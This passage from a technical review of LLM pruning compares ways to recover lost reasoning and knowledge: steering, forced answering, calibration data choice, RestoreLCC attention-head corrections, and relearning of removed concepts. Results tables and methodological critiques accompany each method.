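Across six models, three tests and four levels of sparsity from 0% to 60%, average accuracy rose from 46.5% to 49.1%. The gain was 3.7 points at 60% sparsity, but the unpruned models gained 1.6 points too, so some of the improvement did not come from repairing pruning damage.

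Rerunning the models without steering also fixes some failures. At 60% sparsity, steering corrected about 31% of the DeepSeek-Qwen models' unfinished MATH-500 answers, while rerunning the models with different random choices corrected 17%. For answers that were finished but wrong, steering did no better than rerunning (31.2% against 31.9%). So steering seems to help the models finish their answers without improving their reasoning.

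A model can finish more of its answers without becoming more accurate. SEAL, an earlier method that steers models away from reflection, increased the share of finished answers about as much but lowered accuracy in 40 of 72 comparisons. Banning reflection words had similarly mixed results.

The researchers compared steering with an even simpler treatment: stopping the reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and making the model answer. They also tried recovery training, using small added matrices to change only the surviving weights while the deleted weights stayed at zero. All figures are accuracy percentages.

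| Model, sparsity and test | Original | Pruned | Forced to answer | Steered | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 50%, MATH-500 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 81.9 | 83.6 | 81.7 |
| 7B, 60%, MATH-500 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 75.0 | 73.7 | 74.8 |
| 7B, 70%, MATH-500 | 85.1 | 21.9 | 43.3 | 39.7 | 56.1 |
| 7B, 60%, code | 59.2 | 14.7 | 16.3 | 19.5 | 33.4 |
| 7B, 70%, code | 59.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 14B, 70%, MATH-500 | 88.4 | 15.6 | 31.9 | 22.1 | 58.0 |
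| 14B, 70%, code | 73.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.9 |

Forcing an answer doubled both models' scores on MATH-500 at 70% sparsity. Since this adds nothing to the network, the pruned models must still have been able to work out the extra correct answers.

The researchers take the larger gains from training as a sign that heavy pruning destroys abilities, which only new weight values can restore. But the code results suggest that some of the 14B model's programming ability survived in a damaged form. The training data consisted of solutions to mathematics problems, which seem unlikely to have taught the model to program, so the training probably repaired something that mathematics and code both need. The 7B results are weaker evidence for this, because that model's training solutions came from the unpruned 14B model and may have taught it new skills.

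All six models learned to reason by imitating written solutions, and the tests cover only mathematics and code. It is unknown whether models trained by reinforcement learning fail in the same way.

### Calibrating on the model's own reasoning

Choosing better calibration data may prevent some of this damage. A reasoning model reads a short question and then writes thousands of tokens, so ordinary web text is a poor sample of its work. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, Reasoning-Aware Compression (RAC), a 2026 method by Lucas and colleagues, adds the model's own reasoning to the calibration sample:

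X = [X from the questions, X from the reasoning]

Suppose one input to a layer is active at strength 1 on 1% of question tokens and 20% of reasoning tokens, and a second input is active at the same strength on 50% of question tokens and 1% of reasoning tokens. With 200 question tokens, the first input's norm is about 1.4 and the second's is 10, so Wanda would be more likely to keep weights on the second. After adding 8,000 reasoning tokens, the norms are about 40 and 13, so Wanda would be more likely to keep weights on the first.

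RESP (2025) has the model write new reasoning as pruning proceeds. The main experiments on stopping used outcome-based calibration (OBC), which collects both correct and incorrect solutions and gives more weight to tokens in the steps that most affect the outcome.

The choice of calibration method can determine whether a pruned model works at all. With SparseGPT at 60% sparsity, DeepSeek 7B scored 22.5% on AIME 2025 after calibration with OBC and 0% with RAC. On code, it scored 14.7% with OBC and 2.4% with RAC. Two of the paper's authors also worked on OBC, so an independent comparison would be useful.

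Better calibration mainly helps a model keep an ability rather than regain it. The gap between the two methods also shows that reasoning doesn't disappear at one fixed sparsity level. Even the models that collapsed with RAC kept some ability. The 14B model at 60% sparsity solved 6.1% of the programming problems, but 21.1% when forced to answer.

### Adding corrections to attention heads

Another way to recover an ability is to measure what pruning removed from a model's activations and add it back. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation*, did this for attention heads with a method called RestoreLCC. They ran the same text through the original and pruned models and recorded the difference in each head's output. A singular value decomposition of these differences gives a set of directions vᵢ, and the method learns a correction

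c = Σ βᵢvᵢ + b

where the numbers βᵢ and the vector b come from training on a general set of instructions. The model adds c to the head's output at every token, whatever the text. In LLaMA-7B, correcting 10–25% of the heads takes about 13,000 to 33,000 numbers, compared with over three billion deleted weights at 50% sparsity.

The scores below are averages over seven multiple-choice tests. LoRA, like QLoRA, trains small added matrices.

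| Pruning of LLaMA-7B | Pruned | LoRA | RestoreLCC | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% | 54.1 | 56.3 | 58.8 | 60.0 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 49.0 | 51.7 | 55.0 | 60.0 |
| SlimGPT (structured), 20% | 57.5 | 58.5 | 59.8 | 60.0 |

With Wanda, the correction closed 80% of the gap in accuracy but only 19% of the gap in average loss on ordinary text. Perplexity fell from 7.26 to 6.93, compared with 5.68 for the original model.

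RTE, a test with two possible answers, also accounted for 45% of the total improvement over the seven tests. Its score rose from 54.9% to 69.7%, above the original model's 66.8%, so the gain can't have come only from restoring what pruning removed.

The correction doesn't depend much on the lost components. When Feng and colleagues dropped the directions vᵢ and trained only the free vector b, the average was 57.1, so almost two thirds of the gain remained. In principle, the directions shouldn't limit the result, because each head's output in LLaMA-7B has 128 coordinates, and 128 directions at right angles can add up to any vector of that length. The extra gain from including the directions may come from how they affect training.

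Feng and colleagues also fitted corrections to single tasks, using 100 examples of each. On BoolQ, the yes-or-no test, the score of a model pruned to the 2:4 pattern rose from 69.5% to 77.7%, again above the unpruned model's 75.0%. When they translated some of the learned vectors into tokens, the closest tokens included "yes" and "no". The corrections therefore seem to have adapted the model to the test more than they recovered lost knowledge. Tests that ask for facts without offering answer options would show more clearly whether knowledge came back.

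### Removed concepts that return

Full retraining can restore a removed ability even after researchers delete the neurons most closely associated with it. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained small models to label names of people, places and organizations. They ranked all neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, deleted the top half, and retrained the models on the same task.

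In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million weights, the deletion cut the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.937 to 0.034. Retraining raised it to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and to 0.928 after eight. The concept returned mostly in earlier layers and in neurons that had already responded to similar meanings. These neurons then responded to a mixture of their old concept and the relearned one.

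Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were primed to take over, which would mean the network still contained something useful. But the speed of recovery alone doesn't prove this, because the model originally needed only three passes through the data to learn the task. A fair control would be to delete the same neurons from a version that had never learned the task and check whether it learns just as fast.

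Deleting random neurons from DistilGPT2 lowered its F1 score from 0.443 to 0.219, a larger drop than deleting the neurons associated with place names caused. After eight passes of retraining, the score was 0.453, slightly above the original. The original model had evidently not finished learning, so part of the apparent recovery was new learning.

The result still suggests that someone with suitable training data may be able to put back a dangerous skill that pruning removed. It is also evidence against treating all pruning losses as irreversible, as Yin and colleagues did for losses from pruning small weights. But both studies retrained the model on the tested task, so it is unclear whether the model recovered the ability or learned it again.

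### Blocked or destroyed

When individual weights were pruned to 60% or 70% sparsity, forcing DeepSeek 7B to answer recovered about a third of the points it had lost on MATH-500 at each level. Part of the loss therefore looks like blocked access to ability the model still had. The stopping signal was nearly intact at 60% but badly damaged at 70%, so heavier pruning had harmed the mechanism for stopping as well as the reasoning.

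The loss on code looks much more like real damage. At 60% sparsity, forcing an answer recovered only 4% of what the 7B model had lost, and steering recovered 11%. At 70%, neither recovered anything. The 14B model partly recovered after training on mathematics, which suggests that its programming ability was badly damaged but not destroyed.

The earlier experiments suggest that deleting a super weight can mostly block access to abilities the model still has, while removing a quarter of a model's layers blocks access to some abilities and destroys others. The strongest sign of destruction comes from Minitron, which lost half its layers and did not regain the ability to answer arithmetic problems in a single token, even after long general training.

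Lost facts are the hardest to classify because none of these recovery experiments tested whether a pruned model could once again produce a fact it had stopped recalling.
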